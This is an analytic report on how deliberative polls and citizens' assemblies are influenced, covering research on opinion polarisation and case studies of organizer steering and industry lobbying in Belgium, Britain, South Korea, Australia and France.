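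A group's average can also hide members who moved the other way. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) used a Finnish experiment on immigration to compare participants whose opinions became more extreme with those whose opinions became more moderate. The two groups had similar social backgrounds, knowledge and emotional dispositions. A faction would therefore struggle to predict from members' profiles which of them a discussion would move toward its position.

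### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues gathered the largest body of evidence against Sunstein's worry. They analysed 21 deliberative polls, eleven in the United States and five in Britain, in which 372 small groups discussed topics ranging from crime to the British monarchy. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. The table converts their results to a 0-to-100 scale.

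| Change | Share of pairs | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 1.3 points |
| Polarization | 45.4% | Average moved 2.2 points away from the nearer end |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.8 points toward men's starting average |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | 1.3 points away from theirs |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | No movement |
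| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | 1.5 points away from theirs |

If discussion worked mainly through social pressure, polarization and domination should have occurred in well over half the pairs. Each occurred in slightly fewer than half, and homogenization was only moderately more common than its opposite. Luskin and colleagues infer that participants mostly weighed the merits of the arguments. They also rule out that nobody changed their mind, since individual answers moved by an average of 20 points and group averages by 9.

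Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, co-wrote the paper with Luskin, who has published with him on the format for two decades. They suggest judging other formats by how little those formats polarize participants, a test on which the deliberative poll does well. Their interest in the result gives outsiders a reason to check it, and the data are public.

Some of the small changes may come from asking people the same questions twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online deliberative polls about technology policy, held with Meta, in which control groups answered both surveys without deliberating. The variance of their answers fell by a median of 6.8% in one poll and 5.8% in the other, so their standard deviations fell by about 3%. In the 21 polls, a fall of 1.3 points from a middling standard deviation of 25 is about 5%. Repeating the survey might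 therefore explain half or more of the homogenization.

Regression to the mean might also explain some of the moderation. A group whose first answers happened to put it slightly above the midpoint will tend to drop back on the second survey, which would count as moderation even if the discussion had no effect. Luskin and colleagues compared participants only with their own earlier answers, so they couldn't remove this effect. The data still rule out strong and regular polarization in deliberative polls, but they are poor evidence that the polls make groups more moderate.

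### Who moves, and toward whom

People who talk more do not reliably have more influence. In 2021, an online deliberative poll called Shaping Our Future brought together more than 600 young Americans, mostly through universities. Men spoke about a third longer than women on the first day and about 50% longer on the second. White participants and the most educated also spoke longer. But groups moved toward the men's starting average in only 55% of cases, and the rate was between 48% and 58% under other definitions of the advantaged members. People also did not reliably move toward the most talkative members of their group. The gap between a person's opinion and those of the most talkative members had a significant effect on opinion change for two of eight questions, in opposite directions.

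These rates are a little higher than those in the 21 earlier polls, though still close to half. The participants were not a representative sample. Other formats may protect less well. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, describe an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker in which women had less voice and influence than men under some combinations of gender balance and voting rule. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously or groups with many women decided by majority.

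Goyal and colleagues used transcripts of the Shaping Our Future discussions to look for what predicted changes of opinion. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). A one-point increase in a group's average rating was associated with a 1.6-point shift toward the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale, and a 1.2-point shift among people who had said nothing on that topic. The association was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, but new arguments made no detectable difference.

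Nobody randomly assigned what people said, so speech may not explain the whole link between what was said and how opinions changed. Members whom the briefing had already persuaded would both speak in favour and report a changed opinion. A faction that places a few well-prepared supporters at each table may therefore have less influence than the link suggests.

The same paper proposes a measure called opinion mixing, which shows whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. For every pair of participants, the researchers checked whether the one who was more favourable before the event was still more favourable afterwards. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. The correlation equals 1 if the order stayed the same, even if everyone moved ten points in the same direction.

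In the two Meta polls, where 6,342 and 1,529 people deliberated, this correlation was lower among deliberators than in the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions, respectively. The difference was small. In the larger poll, the median correlation was 0.25 among deliberators and 0.30 in the control group, which means that about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% without it. Opinions also became more spread out among deliberators on 39% of that poll's questions, compared with 3% in the control group.

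Goyal and colleagues think mixing suggests that people really reconsidered their views, but it can't show why. A lobby that converted particular members by misleading them would also cause mixing, so a high rate of mixing is compatible with capture.

### Stating a position at the start

Baccaro and colleagues tested whether the way a discussion opens affects how much a group influences its members. In March 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether long-term foreign residents should have political rights. They met for about 75 minutes in twelve groups, with a moderator who only managed requests to speak, and had no briefing or experts. Students were randomly assigned to groups that used one of three openings.

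| Opening | Average change in support (0–10 scale) | Average size of individual changes | Gain in factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members state and justify a position at once | No significant change | 1.0 point | Yes |
| Members discuss values and facts, then take a position after 40 minutes | No significant change | 1.2 points | Yes |
| Members only introduce themselves | Fell by 1.4 points | 1.8 points | No |

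In the groups that opened with introductions only, members' opinions also depended strongly on the other members' initial opinions. For each extra point of initial support from the typical other member, a person's opinion moved 1.1 points further in favour. In the other groups, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that members of the introductions-only groups felt pressure to conform, because the estimates imply that the same person could have moved in opposite directions depending on the others' initial opinions.

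This conflicts with the usual practice in deliberative polls, where organizers discourage participants from announcing their policy preferences. Luskin and colleagues think public declarations push people toward agreement. In Geneva, early declarations seem to have protected members from group influence, perhaps because people dislike being seen to back down. The same reluctance might stop them from accepting a better argument. Briefings and experts may also change the effect, since they give members something to respond to besides each other. The experiment justifies testing the usual advice, but with only four groups for each opening, it is too small to justify reversing it.

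### Which conditions matter

The studies with the most safeguards found the least polarization, but they differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Membership of groups | Structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schkade and colleagues | Like-minded | Little | More extreme and more alike |
| Grönlund and colleagues | Like-minded or mixed, at random | Rules for deliberation | Like-minded groups did not generally polarize |
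| Luskin and colleagues | Mixed, at random | Balanced briefing, experts, light moderation, private surveys | Little polarization, slight homogenization |
| Baccaro and colleagues | Mixed, at random | Moderator who only managed turns, no briefing or experts | Depended on the opening |
| Goyal and colleagues | Mixed, at random | Balanced briefing, experts, automated moderation, private surveys | Spread of opinion rose on some questions and fell on others |

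Baccaro and colleagues call the deliberative poll a package treatment because it combines information, experts and discussion so closely that nobody can tell which produces the result. Luskin and colleagues suggest three features that may prevent polarization: participants don't have to reach a decision together, they don't declare their preferences publicly during the process, and organizers assign them to groups at random. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on the effect of each feature.

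A few experiments have varied only one condition. Grönlund and colleagues varied who was in the group, and Baccaro and colleagues varied the opening. In an earlier Finnish experiment on nuclear power, which Baccaro and colleagues describe, some groups finished with a secret ballot and others had to write a common statement. Opinions changed by similar amounts in both, but the groups that wrote a statement learned more. This is somewhat reassuring about citizens' assemblies, which must agree on a text, although it was one experiment on one topic. In the Finnish deliberative poll that compared human with automated moderation, opinions became less polarized under both.

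None of these experiments varied whether the briefing was balanced. A faction would be most likely to target that balance, which, if Sunstein's explanation is right, is also what keeps deliberative polls from polarizing.

### What a campaign gains

Suppose a campaign raises the average opinion of an assembly's members from 48 to 54 before they meet. Discussion can be modeled as multiplying the group's distance from the midpoint of 50 by a number *k*. The group polarizes if *k* is above 1 and moderates if *k* is between 0 and 1. This model fits the psychologists' finding that groups near the middle move less than groups far from it.

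| Effect of discussion | Final average without the campaign | Final average with the campaign | Campaign's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizes (*k* = 1.5) | 47 | 56 | 9 points |
| No effect (*k* = 1) | 48 | 54 | 6 points |
| Moderates (*k* = 0.5) | 49 | 52 | 3 points |

After discussion, the campaign's six-point gain becomes 6*k* points. In a body run like the Colorado groups, *k* would be above 1. In the deliberative polls it was probably close to 1 or a little below, so discussion would preserve most of the gain without adding to it. Supporters of deliberation can fairly say that a well-run discussion does not enlarge a small bias, but this evidence does not show that it removes one. Both starting points are also close to the middle, where even a polarizing discussion moves a group only slightly.

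A lobby might raise *k* deliberately. Sunstein reports that groups polarize more when members feel they share an identity and when they face a rival group. Landa and Pevnick expect lobbies to remind members which side they are on. Such a campaign could therefore influence the discussion as well as the opinions people brought to it.

The Geneva results show that groups whose opinions moderate during discussion are not always protected from a campaign. Average support in the introductions-only groups fell from above the midpoint to about the midpoint, but each member's change depended on where the others had started. Taken literally, the estimate for these groups implies that a campaign that raised everyone's starting opinion by 6 points out of 100 would raise their final opinion by about 13, compared with about 7 in the groups whose members stated a position at once. The 13 is very uncertain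 because it comes from only four groups of about ten students. The result still suggests that researchers who want to measure vulnerability to capture should compare groups with different starting opinions and see whether discussion widens or narrows the gap between them.

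## Organizer influence in advisory panels

The experiments on moderators, briefings and polarization usually changed one thing at a time. The organizer of a real panel can influence all of them at once, over several months, and nobody has tested that combined influence in an experiment. The evidence comes from case studies, which can show who made each decision but not what would have happened if somebody else had made it.

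### The permanent citizens' dialogue in Ostbelgien

The parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, set up a permanent citizens' dialogue in February 2019. Citizens' Assemblies of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot and balanced to match the population, each consider one question and adopt recommendations by consensus or a four-fifths majority. A Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members, also drawn by lot, sets the questions by a two-thirds majority, appoints the experts and moderators, and follows up the recommendations. A small Permanent Secretariat of civil servants handles money and logistics and has only an advisory vote in the council. Parliament must give public reasons for rejecting a recommendation, so a lobby has more to gain here than from most advisory panels.

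Between March and May 2023, a researcher interviewed 17 people about the risk of capture for a study published in 2025. They were two of the dialogue's designers, four council members, ten assembly members and one parliamentary administrator. The designers had expected manipulation to be easiest before an assembly met, so they gave former members control of the agenda.

The secretariat does much of the work that the rules assign to the council. It compiles a shortlist of experts, and the council, which has the final say, has always accepted it. One council member explained that members meet once a month for a small fee and don't have time to do most of the work themselves. The same member admitted that the council might find it very difficult to notice if the secretariat manipulated the selection. This is plausible, because a council that sees only the shortlist can't tell whom the secretariat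 left off. Under the rules, a lobby that wanted an assembly on its chosen question would have to win over 16 of the 24 council members. But if the council usually follows the secretariat's advice, the lobby could approach a handful of civil servants instead.

The administrator found it uncomfortable to have so much subtle power and was glad that both parliament and the council were watching. The administrator also said that suitable experts are hard to find, so the secretariat relies mostly on Germans with no stake in Ostbelgien and hopes that the moderator will make up for any bias. But each assembly has only one moderator, a private consultant.

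In one case, the organizers replaced a moderator after assembly members and academic observers complained that he was steering the discussion too much and was not neutral enough. The secretariat had first called a meeting to hear all sides. The study treats this as evidence that separate bodies can keep each other in check. But this moderator's steering was obvious enough for participants to object. The people interviewed described the episode as a poor match between him and the group, and most had never considered that a moderator could be corrupt.

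Outside scrutiny is weak. Even the regional press, which covered the launch, has shown little interest in the recommendations or the discussions behind them. Few members want to return to parliament to present their recommendations, and those who do are mostly older, highly educated men. The council is supposed to monitor whether the government carries out the recommendations, but it asked the secretariat to take on this task as well.

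None of the 17 interviewees reported deliberate capture, but they were a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and willing to talk. Thirteen had some higher education, and people who had quit or lost faith in the dialogue may have been less likely to take part. The interviews are still good evidence of how the dialogue works day to day, since council members had little reason to invent a story about approving lists they hadn't checked. But they are poor evidence that nobody has captured it, because citizens probably wouldn't have known if a lobby had influenced the shortlist, and an official who did know would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

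### Britain's 2007 nuclear consultation

The British government's consultations on nuclear power show what can happen when a commissioner with a declared preference also helps write the briefing. In 2003 the government promised the fullest public consultation before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. In July 2006 it concluded that nuclear power had a role to play, and Greenpeace challenged the decision in court. A High Court judge ruled it unlawful in February 2007 because the consultation had been misleading and inadequate. The government consulted again that May, after announcing its preliminary view that energy companies should have the option of building new stations.

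According to Participedia, 949 people met for a day in nine cities on 8 September 2007 as part of this second consultation. The research company Opinion Leader recruited them, ran the events and had overall responsibility for the slides and handouts. Its client was BERR, the government's business department.

According to The Ecologist's *'Sham' consultation records 46 per cent in favour of nuclear power* (2007), the organizers planned to start from randomly selected households but also balanced the participants by demographic group. Dorfman, in *Nuclear consultation*, points out that one of the supposedly ordinary participants in London had previously run the department's project on public understanding of science. One person could hardly have changed the result, but the case raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked for connections to the client.

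Greenpeace (2007) complained to the Market Research Society, the industry's professional body, that the events had led people toward a pro-nuclear answer. Participants had to respond to statements, including one that nuclear power stations could make an important contribution to cutting emissions, and were asked how satisfied they were with the government's proposal on waste. The handouts showed nuclear and renewable energy in green, and coal, oil and gas in blue. A participant in Newcastle said the film played doom-laden music behind the alternative views and calm music behind the government's. Greenpeace also alleged that Opinion Leader's moderators had sided with the government, but its examples came from earlier meetings with interest groups, not from the citizens' events.

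Dorfman, a University of Warwick researcher and critic of the consultation, adds examples from the handouts. One handout said a major nuclear accident in Britain was less likely than a meteorite more than a kilometre wide hitting the earth. Participants learned only late in the day, halfway down page 17 of another handout, that replacing the existing nuclear stations would cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions by just 4%.

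In October 2008, the Market Research Standards Board, which hears complaints for the society, found that Opinion Leader had broken the rule requiring researchers to take reasonable steps not to lead people toward a particular answer. The board judged some of the information inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, and said this created a material risk of leading participants. It called the breach neither minor nor trivial.

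The ruling also explains how this happened despite several rounds of review. A citizens' advisory board met three times, 30 members of the public took part in a test run, and a group that included both environmentalists and the nuclear industry commented on early drafts. After a workshop, this group had five days to comment on revised drafts, but nobody showed it the final versions. BERR collected the comments, decided how to respond and prepared the final text. Opinion Leader approved BERR's changes without seeing all the comments. It kept no record of who had changed what and why, and it never reviewed the finished materials as a whole.

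Opinion Leader rejected the ruling. Its chief executive, Viki Cooke, said that the society was not competent to judge these new methods and that Greenpeace had started with a predetermined view, according to Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008). The board had acknowledged that the society had no guidelines for this kind of research. The government pointed out that the board had rejected four of Greenpeace's five complaints and said that the events were only one part of a much wider consultation, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. The 949 made up less than a quarter of the more than 4,000 individuals and groups that took part in the consultation.

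Nobody knows how much the materials changed the result, because there was no comparison group with better materials. Dorfman reports that 45% supported new nuclear stations in the final vote and 37% opposed them. The lead was about 76 people, so the two sides would have tied if 38 supporters had voted against. Even a small slant in the materials could have produced the whole lead. The materials did not remove people's worries, though. The Ecologist reports that 89% were concerned about safety and 92% about new waste.

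The ruling does not establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The board found that Opinion Leader had failed to take reasonable precautions, not that anyone had slanted the materials on purpose. It also did not consider whether new nuclear stations would harm the public. Greenpeace also complained about the company's links to Gordon Brown, who had become prime minister in June 2007. The company's chief executive at the time, Deborah Mattinson, was his pollster. According to The Independent, Opinion Leader said she had played no part in the project, and a personal connection does not show that anyone acted on it.

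It is also doubtful that the vote decided anything. Brown had told MPs in July, two months before the events, that the government had decided to continue with nuclear power. In BERR's *Meeting the Energy Challenge* (2008), the white paper that approved new stations, the government said that the consultation was not a referendum and that numbers had not determined the decision. It also reported there that the consultation had shown support for its preliminary view. If the government had already made up its mind, a slanted event could have given it at most the appearance of public approval.

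### The electoral reform assemblies

The strongest evidence that organizers did not determine the outcome comes from three assemblies on how to elect a parliament, held in the Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario and in the Netherlands between 2004 and 2007. Each had more than 100 members, who spent most of a year learning about electoral systems, hearing from the public and debating. Few members had known much about the subject, so they depended heavily on the chair and staff.

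Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues (2011), in *When Citizens Decide*, repeatedly surveyed members during the electoral reform assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. They looked for signs that staff, political parties, interest groups or public hearings had shaped the decisions, and concluded that the members had largely made up their own minds. British Columbia's assembly recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. Ontario's chose a mixed system that combines local seats with party lists. The Dutch assembly recommended keeping the country's party-list system with some changes.

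Repeated surveys are better evidence than the Ostbelgien interviews because researchers recorded members' opinions before anyone knew the result and did not have to rely on what members remembered or suspected. But in the surveyed assemblies, as in most studies of real panels, every member of an assembly had the same teachers. If the staff had made one system look more attractive to everybody, members' opinions would have shifted together, and the shift would have looked like ordinary learning in the surveys.

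Two of the book's five authors had held senior posts in the assemblies. Kenneth Carty was research director in British Columbia, and Jonathan Rose was academic director in Ontario. Their inside knowledge helped them know where to look, but they were also partly judging their own influence.

### Who chooses the organizers

Governments often hire consultants to run panels. Because these consultants need more contracts, they have a reason to avoid results, or complaints about the process, that would embarrass a client. In research by the political scientist Lucy Parry, some practitioners feared that large consultancy firms entering the market cared more about profit than about the ethics of deliberation. This shows a concern within the field, but nobody has compared results from panels run by commercial and non-commercial organizers on the same question, so the effect of the incentive is unknown.

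Opinion Leader's earlier work is an example of a contractor making things easier for its client. In April 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a British regulator, hired the company to run a citizens' jury on genetically modified food. Such juries normally have a panel of people with opposing interests to check that the process is fair. According to a report by a Newcastle University research centre, reprinted alongside Wakeford, Murtuja and Bryant's *Ignoring and suppressing grassroots participation in a northern English town*, senior agency staff said the company had advised them that none was needed. The jury had to decide whether genetically modified food should be on sale in the UK, and one witness objected that he or she could predict a "yes" before giving any evidence. The Newcastle researchers had their own views on how to run juries, so they were not neutral critics.

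The professional rules were also a weak deterrent. After the nuclear ruling, the Market Research Standards Board formally advised Opinion Leader of its breach and required it to correct the process. The code binds research companies but not their clients, so the board had no power over BERR, which had prepared the final drafts.

Ireland mostly runs its citizens' assemblies from within government. The prime minister appoints the chair, who moderates the proceedings, and the secretary, who leads the staff (Saintraint 2026, *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*). Together they run the assembly and decide when to consult its members about how it should work. This conflicts with OECD guidance that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority should run the process. Some critics worry that chairs shape the outcome through their choice of experts.

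Civil servants whom Saintraint interviewed with Jane Suiter replied that the public already trusts them to run core public institutions. They have a point, and contractors carry risks too, as the 2018 recruitment failure showed. Civil servants later brought member selection in-house and made it more rigorous. But their reply is more about whether officials are honest than about who picks the people in charge. No law governs how an Irish assembly starts or who runs it, so each one depends on the government of the day, and the current government has chosen not to hold any. Saintraint also sees a benefit in this informality, because chairs and secretaries have used it to negotiate improvements such as payment for members.

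Political bargaining can also determine an assembly's subject. An independent member of parliament made an assembly on abortion a condition of supporting a minority government. This was ordinary politics rather than capture, because the member acted openly and could not choose the assembly's answer. But it shows that politicians may trade their support in parliament for control of an assembly's agenda.

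Organizers can run a panel without a commissioner, which removes the commissioner's opportunity to steer it but may also make it less likely that anybody acts on the result. Wakeford and colleagues ran a jury this way in a northern English town in 2004, with money from a charitable foundation. The 20 jurors, drawn at random from community organisations and the electoral roll, chose to examine how the police dealt with young people's drinking and drug use. Local politicians asked the organizers to postpone the jury until after an election and refused to give it information. The jurors presented their report to the council leader, but four years later they had heard nothing from the council. The organizers partly blamed themselves for starting without local groups that the council respected.

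### Which kinds of influence leave a trace

These cases document some forms of organizer influence, while others are still only feared. The table also lists what an outsider would need to detect each one.

| Form of influence | Evidence | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The commissioner controls the final briefing | Documented in Britain in 2007 | Saved drafts and a record of changes |
| Staff make choices that the rules give to citizens | Documented in Ostbelgien | Interviews, or minutes compared with the rules |
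| A moderator openly steers the discussion | Documented in Ostbelgien | Complaints from members or observers |
| A contractor favours its client to win more work | Feared by practitioners | Similar panels run by different organizers |
| A lobby pays or pressures an organizer or expert | Feared, with no case among those described here | Financial records or a whistleblower |
| Staff leave an expert or option off a shortlist to help one side | Feared, with no confirmed case | The full list of candidates and the reasons for each rejection |
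| A moderator favours one side through small choices | Feared, though experiments suggest it could work | Recordings of every table |

An organizer who wanted to help one side would do best to rely on omissions and small choices about whom to call on, because these produce no document that an opponent can quote. Panels seldom keep records that would expose either method, and many keep small-group discussions private for good reasons.

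The documented cases therefore probably exaggerate the importance of written materials. Greenpeace could challenge the nuclear handouts because the government had published them and Greenpeace had the staff and motivation to examine them line by line. Even then, the department withheld some records about the complaint, and in June 2010 the information regulator upheld an objection to its handling of the requests, according to ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2010). Most panels have no opponent like Greenpeace. If the expert shortlist in Ostbelgien had a similar slant, there would be no published text to challenge and few journalists to ask about it.

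## Lobbying and campaigns aimed at advisory panels

Greenpeace complained about the British nuclear consultation after the events were over. An interest group that acts sooner has more options. It can argue its case openly to the panel's members, approach them privately, stir up public opinion or attack the panel's credibility. It can also ignore the panel and lobby the government it advises. Accounts of five panels with a lot of money at stake are fairly good evidence of which options groups chose, but weaker evidence of how much difference the choice made.

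### Walking out of a jury in Sydney

In February 2001 a citizens' jury of 11 people in Sydney considered whether New South Wales should require a refundable deposit on drink containers. Environmental groups and local councils wanted the deposit, and drinks and packaging companies opposed it. The political scientist Carolyn Hendriks managed the research project that included the jury. Her 2002 paper, *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups*, describes four meetings where the organizers tried to get both sides to agree on the background papers. The companies said their market surveys already showed what the public thought, questioned the organizers' competence, and lobbied the state premier and the environment minister. The government stood by the project, and the companies withdrew a week before the jury met.

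Their withdrawal also kept their opponents out, because the organizers barred the groups that were still willing to speak so that jurors wouldn't hear only one side. Officials and academics presented the arguments instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they couldn't question the groups directly. A group that expects to lose the argument can therefore gain by leaving if the organizers then exclude the other groups. Organizers could remove this incentive by announcing at the start that they will read out an absent group's written case and let its opponents speak.

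The companies may have misjudged the jury. They expected members to see them as the villains, but many jurors were business people themselves, and the final recommendations took commercial concerns into account. An independent evaluator considered the process a success. Hendriks's later chapter on the case, in *The Politics of Public Deliberation*, is titled "Deliberation Wasted".

Hendriks offers three reasons why groups dislike citizen bodies. The members have no expertise and represent no organization, so established groups on both sides doubt that these citizens belong in the debate. The groups become witnesses instead of participants. They also have to justify their claims in public, which suits some groups much better than others. Hendriks was an organizer whom the companies had attacked, so she is not a neutral judge of their motives, though she had interviewed some of the groups beforehand.

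Hendriks (2006), in *When the Forum Meets Interest Politics*, compared four cases and found that interest groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruptive withdrawal. Groups were most likely to support a citizen body when they had practical reasons to take their case to the public. An environmental group that rarely meets ministers has such a reason, but a company that can already call the minister usually doesn't, unless the minister has promised to follow the members' recommendations.

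### Two nuclear panels in South Korea

In 2017, South Korean President Moon Jae-in asked an independent commission whether to finish two nuclear reactors near Busan, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and, according to Aju Daily, promised to respect its recommendation. He had pledged to cancel the reactors. By then they were about 30% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. The operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, expected a three-month pause in construction to cost it about 100 billion won ($88 million), World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported.

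The commission interviewed about 20,000 people by telephone and then invited 500 people, chosen at random with attention to demographics, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Of these, 478 attended the orientation and 471 voted, Participedia reports. The commission did not try to shield them from the two campaigns. It gave each side one chapter of a 70-page sourcebook to write, and wrote the two introductory chapters itself. Rival experts lectured and answered questions, and members discussed the issue in small groups. In Britain in 2007, by contrast, a government department with a declared preference wrote the final text of the handouts.

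In the final vote, 59.5% of members wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). That is about 280 people against 191, so 45 members would have had to switch to reverse the result. The commission's head said members had grown more convinced over time and many of those in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. Moon's office accepted the recommendation. But when the commission asked about nuclear power in general, 53.2% of members wanted the country to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more.

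The government probably did not steer this panel, because the panel rejected the president's policy. That result would have suited Moon if he privately wanted an excuse to drop his pledge, but there is no evidence that he did. The nuclear industry got the decision it wanted on the two reactors, but probably not by winning members' general sympathy, since a majority voted in the same survey to shrink the industry. The two votes make more sense if members treated the partly built reactors as a separate question from future energy policy.

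Other influences are harder to rule out. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argues that most members had learned from schools, the media and the government over several decades that nuclear power was the future. This is the kind of influence that Landa and Pevnick expect lobbies to seek, and an evenly divided sourcebook can't undo all of it. The same article argues that the debate fell into the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of money already spent. This is only partly fair. The $1.4 billion couldn't be recovered, but it meant the reactors would cost less to finish than to build from nothing, and members could reasonably take that into account. The order of speakers may also have influenced the vote for less nuclear power. Reducing nuclear power had not been a main topic of the deliberation, but the campaign against the reactors raised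 it in its final presentation, shortly before members answered the last survey.

A smaller Korean panel faced a more direct accusation in 2020, when it considered whether to expand spent fuel storage at the Wolseong nuclear plant. The existing storage would be full by March 2022 and construction would take 19 months, so a refusal could have forced the plant to shut. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*, 118 members approved the expansion, 16 opposed it and 11 were undecided. Critics made allegations about people linked to the plant's operator during the recruitment of members, but the government's review committee said it saw no problem with the process.

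Even if the critics were right, a few friendly members could not explain such a large majority. The operator would have needed at least 46 of the 118 supporters to be its own people, in seats opponents would otherwise have filled. The case does expose a gap in the usual quotas, which balance age, gender and region but not employer. A nuclear plant employee who lives nearby is a genuine resident but also has a financial interest in the answer. The Irish assembly on abortion excluded active campaigners, and organizers could also exclude employees of an affected company.

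### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

In 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia pursue a plan to store other countries' used nuclear fuel. The state would have imported 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, according to *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, an article in The Ecologist that opposed the plan. The commission estimated that the state could earn $257 billion in revenue over 120 years, according to Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump*.

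The South Australian government was exploring a plan to store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries, and it asked a jury of about 350 people "under what circumstances, if any", the state could do so. Over three weekends in October and November, jurors heard about 100 witnesses, including specialists in safety and economics and Aboriginal representatives. Two-thirds rejected the plan under any circumstances, and the rest would have pursued it on certain conditions. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, the majority said that they had too little information to support a yes, that Aboriginal people had not consented and that the economic case did not convince them. SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* adds that they did not trust the government to build, run and regulate such a site.

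Supporters and opponents of the plan each suspected the other side of tilting the jury. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* put "randomly" in quotation marks and said the jury was weighted toward people who had opted in. Opponents were well organized. *Loud and Clear*, a campaign group's record of the dispute, reports more than 3,000 people at a rally in Adelaide on 15 October, three weeks before the verdict.

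Organized opponents would have struggled to produce the two-thirds majority against the plan by joining the jury. If all of them voted against it and everyone else split evenly, they would have needed about 117 of the 350 seats, which a campaign can't easily arrange when it doesn't know whom the state will invite. More plausibly, people who were already worried about nuclear waste were more willing to give up three weekends, which would have biased the jury without anyone capturing it. The rally might also have influenced jurors, but it was public, and supporters of the plan had a royal commission's report on their side.

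The Ecologist makes the opposite accusation, that the government set up the jury to manufacture support for the plan. If so, the attempt failed badly, and the case would show that a commissioner who chooses the question and pays for the process can still lose. But The Ecologist is inferring the motive, and the words "if any" left jurors free to refuse. Comparing the volunteers' opinions at recruitment with those of a random sample of the state would give better evidence on either accusation. If two-thirds of the volunteers already opposed the plan, the jury's verdict would reveal little about the effect of deliberation.

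After the vote, the state's premier, Jay Weatherill, signalled that the debate was not over and said all community views must be considered, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). The jurors had rejected the plan, but its supporters could still appeal to the government.

### France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

French industry relied almost entirely on that kind of appeal. In April 2019, after mass protests triggered partly by a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron announced a convention of 150 citizens, drawn by lot, to find socially just ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals.

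The Convention was unusually open to outsiders. Its organizers encouraged members to talk to elected officials, lobbyists and people in their own communities. Members did not defer to the interested parties they heard. When the head of the Paris airports lectured them on the history of the climate, they interrupted and asked what it would take to cut short flights. Most of the experts who discussed a national carbon tax recommended one, and Macron's government had tried to raise such a tax the year before. In questionnaires, a small majority of members favoured the tax at first, but the members rejected it after an angry plenary session and left it out of their proposals.

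Some of the organizers had more success than the industries. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official advisory body, hosted the Convention, and its people held seven of the fifteen seats on the governing committee. Macron had talked of replacing the council with a new chamber. The members' final report contained surprisingly specific proposals to strengthen the council, although its future had no direct link to emissions. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes the proposals as co-constructed by citizens and outsiders. This makes it hard to tell whether members took up the host's cause because they had come to value the council or because its staff had promoted the cause.

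In *Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?*, Verheecke and Petitjean (2021) say that business did not seem to take the Convention seriously until Macron accepted all but three of its proposals in June 2020. Car makers, airlines, pesticide companies and advertisers then began an intense campaign. They worked through trade associations, sympathetic politicians and hired lobbying firms, and portrayed the members in the press as extremists or puppets. In October, four months after the members' last vote, Safran, which makes aircraft engines, invited some of them to visit one of its plants.

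Much of the effort went through ministries that were already sympathetic. The civil aviation authority produced an undisclosed study estimating that the proposed green charge on air tickets would cost 3 billion euros and eliminate 70,000 jobs, and the industry repeated these figures widely. The agriculture ministry wrote a note criticizing a levy on fertilizer. In a longer report, *Lobbys contre citoyens*, Verheecke and Petitjean compared the proposals with the government's bill of February 2021.

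| The members' proposal | The government's bill |
|---|---|
| Ban advertising for products with high emissions | Ban direct advertising only for fossil fuels |
| End domestic flights where a train takes under 4 hours | End them where a train takes under 2.5 hours, with many exceptions |
| Ban sales of new high-emission vehicles from 2025 | Aim to keep them below 5% of sales, with a looser definition |
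| Require owner-occupiers and landlords to renovate homes | Require landlords only |
| Charge a levy on nitrogen fertilizer | Consider it in 2024 if use does not fall as planned |

Verheecke and Petitjean, who work for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, conclude that almost nothing remained of the members' ambition. A later study by Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, is less bleak. It found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations as written and 51% in modified form, leaving 29%, or about 43 of the 149. But "modified" can cover both a small adjustment and a flight ban that no longer applies to most of the flights originally included.

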